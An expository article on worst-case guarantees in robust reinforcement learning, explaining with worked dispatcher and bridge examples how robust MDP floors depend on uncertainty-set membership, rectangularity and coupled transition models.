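# What worst-case guarantees in robust reinforcement learning assume

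## What a worst-case guarantee states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting rewards. It usually looks for the rule of behaviour with the highest average reward in one environment, often a simulator or a model that engineers have estimated from records. Robust reinforcement learning accounts for the fact that the real environment may differ from that one. It considers a set of environments and looks for a rule whose average reward stays above a floor in all of them.

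Such a floor is a theorem with premises, so its usefulness to someone who runs the system depends on whether those premises hold in that system.

### A dispatcher and two roads

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state for every pair of a state and an action. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) use a three-state MDP, without a concrete setting, that a reader can solve by hand.

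A dispatcher at a depot sends a van out by the north road or the south road. On each trip exactly one road is clear, and it is the north road with probability p. A van on the clear road arrives in a good state, G, and earns a reward of 1, while a van on the blocked road arrives in a bad state, B, and earns nothing. The van then returns to the depot and the dispatcher chooses again. The number p fully determines the kernel of this MDP.

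The dispatcher's rule for choosing is a policy. "Always north" is a stationary policy, since it looks only at the current state, and so is "toss a coin each time". A rule such as "go north until a van gets stuck, then switch" uses the past and is therefore history-dependent. The measure of a policy is its return, the expected sum of rewards with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Take γ = 0.9. A round trip lasts two steps, so a success on the first trip counts for 0.9, on the second for 0.9³, or about 0.73, and so on. A van that always found the clear road would collect γ/(1−γ²), or 4.74. If a stationary policy picks north with probability x, its return is that maximum times the chance of picking the clear road:

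$$R = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,\bigl[xp + (1-x)(1-p)\bigr]$$

Suppose the dispatcher's records put p at 0.65. The best policy for that value is always north, with a return of 3.08. That return may be too high, because anyone who picks the policy that looks best under an estimated model tends to pick one that looks better than it is because of errors in the estimate. Ou and Bi (2024), in their review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, call this the optimizer's curse and add that in a sequential problem the same error does harm at every stage of the plan.

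Because the records are limited, the dispatcher accepts that p could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. This interval defines the uncertainty set, which is the set of kernels the policy is meant to handle.

| Policy | p = 0.4 | p = 0.65 | p = 0.9 | Lowest return over the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 1.89 | 3.08 | 4.26 | 1.89 |
| Always south | 2.84 | 1.66 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Toss a fair coin | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

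The coin has the highest worst-case return of the three. No policy can guarantee more, however it uses past trips, because the set includes p = 0.5, where each road is clear half the time and every policy earns exactly 2.37. If the estimate of 0.65 is correct, choosing the coin lowers the return by 0.71.

### The guarantee is a conditional

In general form, the dispatcher has solved a robust MDP. Write 𝒫 for the uncertainty set and R(π, P) for the return of policy π under kernel P. The problem is to find

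$$z^* = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

The floor is z*, here 2.37, and a policy π* that attains it is an optimal robust policy. Grand-Clément proves that an optimal policy always exists, and that a worst kernel also exists when the set is closed and bounded. The policy is fixed before the minimum is taken, so each policy is evaluated under the kernel that is worst for it. The "adversary" or "nature" in textbook descriptions of this as a game stands for the minimum, and the formula doesn't require that anyone is trying to harm the dispatcher.

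Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, posed the max-min problem for discounted rewards and solved it with a version of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The modern field dates from 2005. Ou and Bi recount that Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended the standard recursive method for MDPs to worst-case values that year.

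Now let P₀ be the true kernel, the one that governs the real roads. The guarantee reads:

$$\text{if } P_0\in\mathcal{P},\quad\text{then } R(\pi^*, P_0)\ \ge\ z^*$$

The proof is that a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member of it. If P₀ lies outside the set, the theorem gives no reason to expect the floor to hold, though it may still hold by luck. For example, at p = 0.3 the coin-tossing dispatcher still earns 2.37.

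In practice nobody knows whether P₀ is in the set, because people build the set from data and the data could have misled them. The guarantee then takes a statistical form, which Grand-Clément sets as an exercise:

$$\Pr\bigl[R(\pi^*, P_0)\ge z^*\bigr]\ \ge\ \Pr\bigl[P_0\in\mathcal{P}\bigr]$$

Whenever the data produce a set that contains P₀, the conditional applies and the return reaches z*. The probability that the return reaches z* is therefore at least the probability that the set contains P₀.

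*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) uses an observed history to construct a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1−β. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. If the region contains the true parameters, the policy performs at least as well as its worst case, so this lower bound holds with confidence 1−β.

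The probability in that statement is over the draw of the data, and both the set and z* change with the draw. If a great many dispatchers each built a 95 percent region from their own records, at least 95 percent of them would get a floor that the real return does not fall below. The figure does not mean that a given van earns its floor in 95 weeks out of 100. The inequality also assumes that P₀ is one fixed kernel, the same while the records accumulate and after the policy goes into service.

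A larger set is more likely to contain the true model, but it can only lower the guaranteed return or leave it unchanged. If the records supported an interval from 0.6 to 0.9 for p, the dispatcher would send every van north and could guarantee 2.84. If p is in that range, a guarantee of 2.37 is valid but conservative, meaning that it is well below the true worst case. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russel, 2019) therefore calls for the smallest set that is still large enough to make the solution a lower bound.

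### What the formula takes for granted

The proof needs only one comparison. The other assumptions enter earlier, through the choice of the set and the definition of R. If either does not match the real system, the theorem can be valid and still not apply to that system.

Membership, the premise that the true model lies in the uncertainty set, is the one the guarantee makes explicit. If the dispatcher assumes that p lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and sends every van north, but the true p is 0.3, the return is 1.42, half the guaranteed 2.84.

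The example has one unknown number, but most problems have many, and the guarantee depends on whether the set lets them vary independently. If a second depot in the same valley had its own p, snow would shift both numbers together. A set that lets the adversary combine any value for one depot with any value for the other is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the worst case at each state independently of the other states. A set that ties both numbers to the snowfall is coupled. The same records can yield two different floors, depending on which kind of set the analyst chooses.

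R(π, P) contains a single P, so the kernel stays fixed for the whole run. Suilen, Badings and colleagues call this static uncertainty in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature may choose a new kernel at every step. A variant in Grand-Clément's notes shows why the difference matters. The dispatcher knows that p is either 0 or 1, so one road is always clear and the other always blocked. A history-dependent policy that chooses the first road by coin toss, learns from that trip which road is clear, and takes the clear one from then on guarantees a return of 4.29, while the best stationary policy guarantees 2.37. But if the blockage moves to the other road after the first trip and stays there, the history-dependent policy sends every later van down the blocked road. Its return drops to 0.45, even though the kernel was in the set at every step.

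A false report does the same damage. If the roads stay the same but somebody swaps the message about the first trip, the dispatcher hears "stuck" when the van got through and "arrived" when it did not. The return is again 0.45 against a floor of 4.29, even though the kernel is in the set and never changes. The formula protects against wrong transition probabilities but assumes that the policy sees the true state. Real disturbances can also occur outside the transition probabilities. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark with more than 60 tasks for testing robust methods, covers disturbances to the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and to the environment's dynamics.

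The floor of 2.37 applies to the average discounted total over all runs, so a single run can fall below it. Under the coin-tossing policy, the first five vans all get stuck in one run out of 32, and the discounted total in such a run cannot exceed 1.65, whatever happens later. Someone who cares about bad runs, or about a limit that no run should cross, needs a bound on a different quantity.

The last premise is that the minimum was actually computed. This is easy in the two-road example, because the return of a stationary policy is linear in p, so the worst case is at one end of the interval. With several uncertain states, the return contains products of the unknown probabilities, and a downhill search from some starting kernel can stop at a point that is not the global minimum. Grand-Clément shows that for a general convex set, deciding whether one given policy's worst-case return is below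 a given number can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all large instances quickly. If a search stops before reaching the minimum, the return it reports is too high, and the policy's actual return could fall below it.

### Three things called robust

The literature uses the word "robust" for results that relate to the formula above in quite different ways. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, lists each method separately, with the kind of shift it is supposed to withstand, so that users do not treat robust reinforcement learning as one uniform class. The most important distinction for understanding what a guarantee assumes is between a proved bound, an optimal solution and a trained network.

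A proved bound, or certificate, is a number that a given policy's return cannot fall below under perturbations up to a stated size. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, present certificates as a way out of the cycle in which defenders harden a policy and attackers adapt. In their setting, the adversary changes what the policy observes but not the true state, within a budget for the whole run. The exact minimum is again too hard to compute, so they solve an easier problem, minimizing over a larger set of perturbations. The result can be lower than the true minimum but never higher, so it is still a valid bound. It does not show whether another policy would have done better.

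An optimal solution of a robust MDP achieves z*, the highest worst-case return that any policy can reach over the chosen uncertainty set. If the solver found the true minimum over the set, z* is also a proven lower bound on that policy's return for every model in the set. Both z* and the policy's optimality depend on the set, and a different set may well have a different best policy.

The third kind is a neural network trained against disturbances, either by feeding it perturbed inputs or by penalising it when small changes in the input alter its behaviour. It has test scores but no guaranteed minimum performance. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) show how far apart the two can be. They re-implemented five earlier training methods, added their own, and tested the resulting agents on three simulated walking and running robots.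 They ran 2,328 trained attackers against each agent, all of which tamper with its observations; earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 200. The settings that made an attacker strong against one agent were often useless against another, so a small collection of attackers can easily miss the most damaging one.

WocaR-RL, an earlier method, trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return. On the HalfCheetah robot, the agent that Andam and colleagues trained with it earned about 5,666 per episode without an attack and −89 under its strongest attacker. An agent trained with their own method still earned 4,111 on the same robot under its strongest attacker. That is far better, but it is only the lowest score that the tested attackers produced, and there is no proof that another attacker could not lower it further. A guarantee needs a lower bound on the worst-case return, whereas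 a successful attack gives an upper bound, which testing more attackers can only reduce.

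## Rectangularity and why the algorithms need it

Computing the floor z* means finding a minimum over the uncertainty set, which can be intractable when the set has an arbitrary shape. Most researchers avoid this problem by assuming the set is rectangular, meaning that the unknown probabilities at one state don't restrict those at another. Under that assumption, a version of the standard method for MDPs works.

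### Two kinds of product

Write P_sa for a kernel's next-state distribution at state s under action a, and P_s for the bundle of distributions at state s, one per action. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product of separate sets for the states, and sa-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product of separate sets for the state-action pairs:

$$\text{s-rectangular: }\ \mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_s \qquad\qquad \text{sa-rectangular: }\ \mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa}$$

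A Cartesian product contains every combination of elements from its component sets. Two unknown numbers that vary independently over two intervals can form any pair in a rectangle, but if they are tied together, the possible pairs might form only a diagonal line across it. Grand-Clément gives an equivalent test for s-rectangularity. A set of kernels is s-rectangular exactly when, for any two kernels in the set, combining the transitions of some states from one with those of the remaining states from the other always produces a kernel that is also in the set.

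Whether an uncertainty set is rectangular can depend on small differences in wording. In the talk *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) contrast two ways of bounding the error in an estimated kernel. The set is rectangular if each probability may be off by at most ε, but not if the errors may add up to at most ε over the whole kernel, because a large error at one state then reduces the error allowed at the others.

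Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but the converse is false. For example, the dispatcher's set is s-rectangular because only the transitions out of the depot are uncertain, but it is not sa-rectangular because the same number p governs both actions. To make it sa-rectangular, the dispatcher would have to let the two probabilities vary independently, from 0.4 to 0.9 for the north road being clear and from 0.1 to 0.6 for the south road. The result is the sa-rectangular extension of the original set, the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it. It includes a kernel in which the two roads are clear with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, although the dispatcher knows that exactly one road is clear on every trip, so the probabilities must sum to 1.

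### Whether nature sees the action

Ou and Bi, following a 2007 thesis by Le Tallec, interpret the two definitions as two orders of play between the decision-maker and nature. Under sa-rectangularity, nature sees the action and then chooses the transition probabilities for that action. Under s-rectangularity, nature knows the policy, including the probability it gives each action, but must choose transition probabilities for all the actions at a state before seeing which one is picked.

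This changes which policy is best, even though the records and the interval for p stay the same. When nature commits first, tossing a coin protects the dispatcher, because any p that hurts the northbound vans helps the southbound ones. The worst-case return is 2.37. When nature moves after the coin has landed, it can set the chance of a clear road to 0.4 for a northbound van and 0.1 for a southbound one. The coin's worst-case return then drops to 1.18, and the best policy is to go north every time, with a worst-case return of 1.89.

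In an sa-rectangular problem, randomising never helps, because a mixture of actions earns the average of their separate worst cases, and an average cannot exceed the best of them. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that in some s-rectangular problems every optimal policy randomises. Grand-Clément shows that the number of actions the policy needs to mix at each state is at most one more than the number of dimensions in which that state's set can vary. The dispatcher's set varies in one dimension, p, so two actions would be enough even if there were ten roads.

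A system operator should choose between the s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets based on the source of the uncertainty. Snowfall does not depend on which road the van takes, so the s-rectangular set describes the valley better. The sa-rectangular set would be justified if somebody watched the van leave and then closed the road ahead of it.

### One step of the recursion

The standard method for an ordinary MDP computes a value for each state, meaning the return that a run starting there can expect. The value of a state is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over the transition probabilities at that state:

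$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr]$$

Here π(s,a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. For an sa-rectangular set the minimum splits by action, and the equation simplifies to

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{P_{sa}\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr]$$

Robust value iteration starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Suppose the current guess gives the depot a value of 2. A van in the good state G collects 1 and returns to the depot, so G gets 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the bad state B gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Going north is then worth 0.9 × [2.8p + 1.8(1−p)], and going south is worth 0.9 × [2.8(1−p) + 1.8p].

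| Choice at the depot | p = 0.4 | p = 0.9 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.98 | 2.43 | 1.98 |
| South | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Fair coin | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.07 |

The s-rectangular step picks the coin and raises the depot's value from 2 to 2.07. The sa-rectangular step compares only the two roads, picks north and lowers the value to 1.98. It computes the northern minimum at p = 0.4 and the southern minimum at p = 0.9, even though p cannot have both values at once.

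Repeated steps converge to the 2.37 and 1.89 found above. Each step multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, here 0.9, so 44 steps cut it by at least a factor of a hundred. Grand-Clément proves that the recursion converges to a unique solution for any closed and bounded set, rectangular or not, but whether that solution is the worst-case return depends on the set's shape.

### One kernel for all the minima

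The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum at every state, while the guarantee is defined by a single minimum over complete kernels. For a fixed stationary policy, the two agree if the set of kernels is s-rectangular. Solving the recursion for that policy, without the maximum, gives a worst bundle P_s at each state. These bundles together form one kernel, which is in the set because a product contains every combination. Under this kernel, the policy's value at every state equals the recursion's solution, and no kernel in the set gives a lower value at any state. The argument uses the product structure only to show that the assembled kernel is in the set.

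Grand-Clément explains this by treating the search for a worst kernel as an MDP. The states are the same, nature is the decision-maker, and its actions at state s are the bundles in 𝒫_s. In an ordinary MDP, a policy can combine any choice at one state with any choice at another, so the set of stationary policies is a product. Rectangularity lets nature combine its choices across states in the same way, so the usual algorithms also solve nature's problem.

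In a simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, the states are linked by a storm that always closes one side of a valley, the east with probability p and the west with probability 1−p, where p could be anything from 0 to 1. The day's single trip starts from the east depot or the west depot, each with probability one half. A van from the east depot always goes out and earns 1 if its road is open, so its expected reward is 1−p. A van from the west depot can stay in and earn nothing. It can also go out, earning 1 if its road is open and losing 1 if it is closed, for an expected reward of 2p−1.

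Under the policy that always sends the western van out, the worst case for the east is p = 1, with an expected reward of 0, and the worst case for the west is p = 0, with an expected reward of −1. The recursion averages the two and gives −0.5. This is the return under a kernel outside the set, because p cannot be 1 and 0 at once. For any single p, the policy's expected return is ½(1−p) + ½(2p−1) = p/2, which is never below 0.

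When an analyst applies the recursion to a coupled set, it solves the problem for the larger s-rectangular extension of that set. Its answer is therefore still a valid lower bound on the return for the coupled set, but it is too low.

### What goes wrong in coupled sets

The valley example also shows that a coupled set may have no policy that is best from every starting distribution. If the trip is certain to start in the west, the dispatcher should keep the van in, which guarantees 0, because any chance of sending it out gives an expected loss at p = 0. If the trip may start at either depot, keeping the western van in still guarantees only 0, because p = 1 closes the eastern road. Sending it out half the time guarantees 0.25 whatever p is, because the western van does well exactly when the eastern one does badly. So the right decision in the west depends on whether the trip could have started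 in the east, even though the dispatcher knows where the van is. A record of past trips doesn't help, since there is only one trip.

This cannot happen in an s-rectangular problem if the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its kernels. One stationary policy is then optimal from every starting state. Without convexity, a stationary policy may be suboptimal, as it was for the dispatcher who knew that p was either 0 or 1 and gained by learning from the first trip. An sa-rectangular set needs only to be closed and bounded for the same result to hold.

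The computational problem is worse. Evaluating a single policy is NP-hard even when the policy has no choices to make. Grand-Clément's proof adapts an argument by Joel Goh and coauthors that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is also NP-hard. That problem is to decide whether a network of one-way links has a tour that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start.

The proof turns the network into a robust MDP whose states are the n nodes, each with a single action. The reward is 1 at the starting node and 0 elsewhere. Nature may choose any transition probabilities along the links, provided that, for every node, the probabilities of moving into it from all the nodes add up to one. This condition couples the states. Since only the starting node gives a reward, nature tries to delay each return to it.

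The coupling condition limits how long nature can delay. It forces the process to spend equal time, in the long run, at all the nodes it keeps visiting, so the average time between returns to the start is at most n steps. For a given average, irregular return times also produce a higher discounted sum than regular ones. The return therefore cannot be lower than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}$$

and it equals this bound only if the process comes back after exactly n steps every time. If the network has a tour, nature can follow it and attain the bound. For the converse, a theorem of Birkhoff shows that any kernel that meets the coupling condition is a mixture of permutations, each of which sends every node to exactly one successor. If the process always returns after exactly n steps, each permutation in the mixture must pass through all n nodes before it comes back, which makes it a tour. A fast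 method for deciding whether the worst-case return is at most 1/(1−γⁿ) would thus decide quickly whether a tour exists.

With four nodes and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2.91. Dropping the coupling condition makes the set s-rectangular and the calculation easy, but it also changes the problem. If the network has a reachable loop that avoids the starting node, nature can now steer the process into that loop and keep it there. The worst-case return is then 1, the reward for the first step alone.

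### The recursion requires a rectangular set

The hardness proof concerns coupled sets in general, so the recursion could still be correct for coupled sets with some special shape. In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) looked for a condition that would identify every such shape. They call it the simultaneous solvability property.

The test for the property assigns each state its own linear function of that state's transition probabilities. The set has the property if, for every such assignment, a single kernel in the set minimizes all the functions at once. The valley's set fails this test because the eastern van's reward is lowest at p = 1 and the western van's at p = 0.

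Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for a closed and bounded set, the recursion gives the correct worst-case return of every stationary policy, for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions, if and only if the property holds. One direction is the assembly argument above, which needs only a kernel that attains the separate minima. For the other direction, they choose the costs as rewards, set γ to 0 so that only the first step counts, and use a policy that picks all actions with equal probability. If the starting distribution is uniform over the states, the recursion then gives the average of the separate minima. For this value to be correct, some kernel in the set must attain it. No state can contribute less than its own minimum, so under this kernel every state must contribute exactly its minimum, and the kernel therefore solves all the problems at once.

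In his 2026 notes, Grand-Clément proves that separate minimisation always works for a closed and bounded set if and only if the set's convex hull, meaning the set together with all mixtures of its members, is s-rectangular. If separate minimisation always works, every linear cost has the same minimum over the convex hull as over its rectangular extension. If the extension contained a kernel outside the hull, some flat surface would separate that kernel from the hull, and the corresponding linear cost would have a lower minimum over the extension. The extension therefore contains no such kernel, and the hull is s-rectangular. The theorem also covers the full robust MDP, where the recursion returns the optimal floor over the convex hull for all rewards, discount factors and starts only if the hull is s-rectangular. A parallel theorem links the simpler recursion, which minimises separately for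 each action, to sa-rectangular hulls.

The convex hull appears in the theorem because points inside the hull don't change the minimum of a linear cost. Suppose two states have one unknown probability each, and the possible pairs of probabilities are the four corners of the unit square and its centre. This set is not rectangular, since it contains (½, ½) and (0, 0) but not (0, ½). Yet some corner always does at least as well as the centre, so a single point in the set still attains both states' separate minima. The hull is the whole square, which is rectangular.

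Grand-Clément's notes derive the same restriction from the behaviour of optimal policies, without mentioning the recursion. Suppose a set is convex, closed and bounded, and the problem has at least two states and two actions. If, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal from all starting distributions, the set must be s-rectangular. If that policy can always be deterministic, the set must be sa-rectangular. In the example of the dispatcher's coin, nature must choose one p for both roads, so it cannot hold both to their minimum at once, and a policy that mixes the roads can gain from this.

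Grand-Clément and colleagues use "tractable" in their title for sets on which the recursion is correct, so a different algorithm might still handle a particular coupled set. Their talk lists gradient-based methods as a next step. The theorems also require the recursion to work for all rewards. If the reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state, the recursion is also correct for some coupled sets, including models in which a few shared factors drive all the transitions. For those problems, the s-rectangular extension has the same worst case as the coupled set, so the coupling does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

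### How hard the rectangular problems are

Rectangularity makes the problem feasible to solve, but its exact difficulty was still partly unknown in 2026. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies how hard it is to decide whether some policy guarantees at least a given return when the sets are described by linear inequalities, the form that practitioners usually supply.

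For sa-rectangular sets, Pérez shows that a fixed policy can be evaluated in polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy guarantees a given return is therefore in NP, because if such a policy exists, there is a deterministic one that can be checked in polynomial time. If the discount factor is fixed, robust policy iteration finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. For s-rectangular sets, Pérez proves only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough, which still allows exponential running time. Part of the difficulty is that an optimal policy may require irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and γ = ½ in which the optimal policy must choose one action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73.

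Evidence also suggests that the exact problem is hard even for rectangular sets. Pérez shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for it, with the discount factor allowed to vary, would solve parity games in polynomial time. Parity games are games on graphs used in software verification, and whether they can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

Approximate answers take much less computation, and recent work has reduced it further for s-rectangular sets. Ho and colleagues consider sets that limit how far each state's transition probabilities can deviate from the estimated ones, summed over its actions. Earlier work used general-purpose solvers for the max-min problem at each state, and Ho and colleagues replace them with simpler calculations. To test whether nature can push the value of a state down to some level β, the algorithm finds, for each action, the smallest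 deviation that lowers that action's value to β. Every action has to be lowered because the decision-maker could otherwise choose one worth more than β. If these deviations add up to no more than the limit, β is attainable, and the lowest attainable β is the new value of the state.

Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than state-of-the-art commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than the algorithms for ordinary MDPs. This weakens one practical argument for sa-rectangular sets, that they are much easier to compute with. Keeping the links between actions at the same state is now practical, but the recursion still can't handle links between different states.

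### How the assumption entered the field

According to Grand-Clément, Satia and Lave's 1973 paper already used sets that the field now calls sa-rectangular. Economists were using the word "rectangular" by 2003, when Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider applied it to sets of beliefs about a sequence of future events. In Ou and Bi's version, a set is rectangular if combining the probabilities for the next step from one belief in the set with the probabilities for everything afterwards from others always gives a belief that is also in the set. Ou and Bi connect this condition with time consistency, the requirement that a plan that is best today should still look best tomorrow.

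Two years later, Iyengar used a condition of this kind for robust MDPs, and Nilim and El Ghaoui used the product form. Both papers stressed that the assumption was essential for solving the problem but, as Ou and Bi note, neither proved it. Bagnell and coauthors had already published a hardness proof for general sets in 2001, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem gave a different one in 2013. The 2013 paper also introduced the name "s-rectangular" for the weaker assumption, which Le Tallec had called "state-rectangular" in his thesis. It showed that stationary policies still suffice for convex sets of this kind. Ou and Bi find no complete agreement on a rigorous definition, and they warn that the competing versions differ in substance.

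Historically, rectangularity was assumed for computational reasons. It lets the recursion work, and a 2024 proof shows that the recursion needs it. This is not evidence that the unknown probabilities in a real system vary independently from state to state, and Ou and Bi write that in practice they often do not. An analyst who wants to use the recursion may therefore have to enlarge the set beyond what the records support. If the records limit the total error to 0.1 across 100 states, the smallest s-rectangular set containing all the permitted kernels allows an error of 0.1 at every state at once, or 10 in total.

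## Environmental changes that share a cause

The transition probabilities of different states often change together. For example, snow slows every road in a valley, and a worn joint alters every movement a robot makes. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) identifies shared parameters and hidden common factors as natural sources of such links. The robust Bellman equation does not account for these links. Its lower bound on return still holds when the changes share a cause, but the bound can be so low that the planner chooses a worse policy.

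Researchers have therefore proposed coupled sets that keep some calculation feasible. Several of these sets exclude simultaneous changes, so a common cause that produces several changes at once can break a guarantee that would have held with a rectangular set.

### Why the rectangular floor stays valid

The s-rectangular extension Rec(𝒞) of a coupled set 𝒞 contains every kernel in 𝒞, so for every policy π,

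$$\min_{P\in \mathrm{Rec}(\mathcal{C})} R(\pi,P)\ \le\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{C}} R(\pi,P)$$

The argument does not depend on why the states change together or how closely. Even if one cause controls every transition in the system, the rectangular floor holds as long as each state's transitions stay within that state's own set.

A common cause can violate that last condition too. If the analyst set each road's range from mild winters, a hard winter may push all the roads out of their ranges at once.

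### Two bridges in one wind

An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by crossing bridge A and then bridge B. A failed crossing ends the trip with a reward of 0, and rewards are not discounted. The same wind blows at both bridges for the whole trip. The agent can instead take a detour that avoids both bridges and is worth 0.40 in any wind.

Suppose the agent crosses bridge A with probability 0.5 and bridge B with probability 0.9 in a north wind, and the two probabilities are swapped in a south wind. In either wind it crosses both bridges with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which makes the bridges better than the detour. The rectangular extension also contains a kernel with probability 0.5 at both bridges, which no wind produces. This lowers the worst-case probability of crossing both to 0.25, so a planner who relies on the extension sends the agent on the detour.

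Now suppose the north wind is bad for both bridges, with 0.5 on each, and the south wind is good for both, with 0.9 on each. The true worst case and the rectangular floor are both 0.25, and the detour is the right choice. Inspecting each bridge separately would give a range from 0.5 to 0.9 in both situations. Distinguishing them requires records of how the two bridges did in the same wind.

A designer who finds 0.25 too pessimistic might assume that at most one bridge goes bad on any trip. The worst-case return under that assumption is 0.45, and the agent takes the bridges. If the north wind makes both bridges bad, the agent's return is 0.25.

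| Effect of the winds | Planner's set | Stated floor for the bridges | True worst case for the bridges | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wind is bad for one bridge | Rectangular | 0.25 | 0.45 | Detour, 0.40 |
| One wind is bad for both | Rectangular | 0.25 | 0.25 | Detour, 0.40 |
| One wind is bad for both | At most one bridge goes bad | 0.45 | 0.25 | Bridges, 0.25 |

In the first row, the rectangular planner's mistake lowers the guaranteed return by 0.05, but the guarantee it computes still holds, whereas the one computed in the last row is false. The rectangular planner's pessimism grows with the length of the route, however. With ten bridges in five such pairs, where each wind is bad for one bridge of every pair, the true worst case is 0.45⁵, or about 0.018, while the rectangular floor is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

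### Limits on how many states go wrong

The designer's assumption in the last row is a small case of a model that Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu published in 2012 under the name "Lightning does not strike twice". As Grand-Clément describes it, the model has a nominal kernel P̂, which holds in normal conditions, and a rectangular set of possible deviations from it. Nature sees each action before choosing the transition probabilities, but can depart from P̂ at most k times in any run.

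The planner can solve this problem exactly by keeping count. Let v(s, j) be the value of state s when nature has j deviations left. For j of at least 1,

$$v(s,j)=\max_a\ \min\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',j)\bigr],\ \min_{P_{sa}\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',j-1)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

The first term is the value if nature saves its deviation, and the second is the value if it uses one. At j = 0 only the first term remains. In the bridge example, let each bridge's success probability be 0.9 nominally and 0.5 under a deviation, with k = 1. Bridge B then has value 0.5 if nature still has its deviation and 0.9 if it has used it. At bridge A, saving the deviation gives 0.9 × 0.5 and using it gives 0.5 × 0.9, so the floor is 0.45 either way.

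The calculation assumes that the planner knows j, which requires knowing whether each past transition followed P̂. Grand-Clément stresses that this is far from the usual model, in which the planner sees only states and actions. For example, a planner that sees only that it crossed a bridge can't tell whether the probability of crossing was 0.9 or 0.5.

The missing information can change the guarantee. Suppose bad wind lowers the probability of crossing A only from 0.9 to 0.8, but still lowers the probability of crossing B from 0.9 to 0.5. A ferry beside B succeeds with probability 0.7 in any wind, and the wind can be bad at one crossing at most. A planner who can tell whether the wind was bad at A can guarantee 0.63 by sending the agent over B if it was and using the ferry otherwise. A planner who learns only that the agent got over A can guarantee at most 0.59, by choosing bridge B about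 one time in five. The recursion gives 0.63, but this guarantee doesn't hold for a system without a wind gauge, because the system can't follow the policy that achieves it.

Mannor and his coauthors later generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets, in which k has a different meaning. Learning the transition probabilities at some states may narrow down what is possible in a group of other states that the agent has not visited yet. A set is k-rectangular if, for every such group, at most k different sets of possibilities can result. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because the transition probabilities at one state give no information about those at another. A limit of K deviations gives k = K + 1, since only the number of remaining deviations matters.

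This definition can describe a real common cause. In the two-bridge problem, the set of possible success probabilities at bridge B contains both values while the wind is unknown, and only one of them once the transition probabilities at A reveal the wind. That gives three possible sets, so the uncertainty set is 3-rectangular. A recursion that tracks which of the three applies finds the true worst case, which is 0.45 when each wind is bad for one bridge and 0.25 when one wind is bad for both.

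The extra bookkeeping multiplies the number of states by at most k, but k can be very large. With ten weather scenarios, past observations may leave any non-empty subset of them possible, so there can be up to 1,023 cases. The method also requires a finite horizon in which the agent visits each state at most once, and the planner must again observe the transition probabilities themselves.

### Factor models

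A different approach describes the shared cause directly. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, build every row of the kernel from the same r probability distributions, called factors:

$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i(s')$$

Each factor wⁱ is a distribution over next states. The weights u_sa(i) are non-negative, add up to 1 and are known, while the factors are uncertain. In a model of a patient's health, for example, the factors could be a few typical courses of a disease, and the weights could be how much each course contributes under a given condition and treatment. If one course turns out worse than expected, the outlook changes for every condition to which it contributes.

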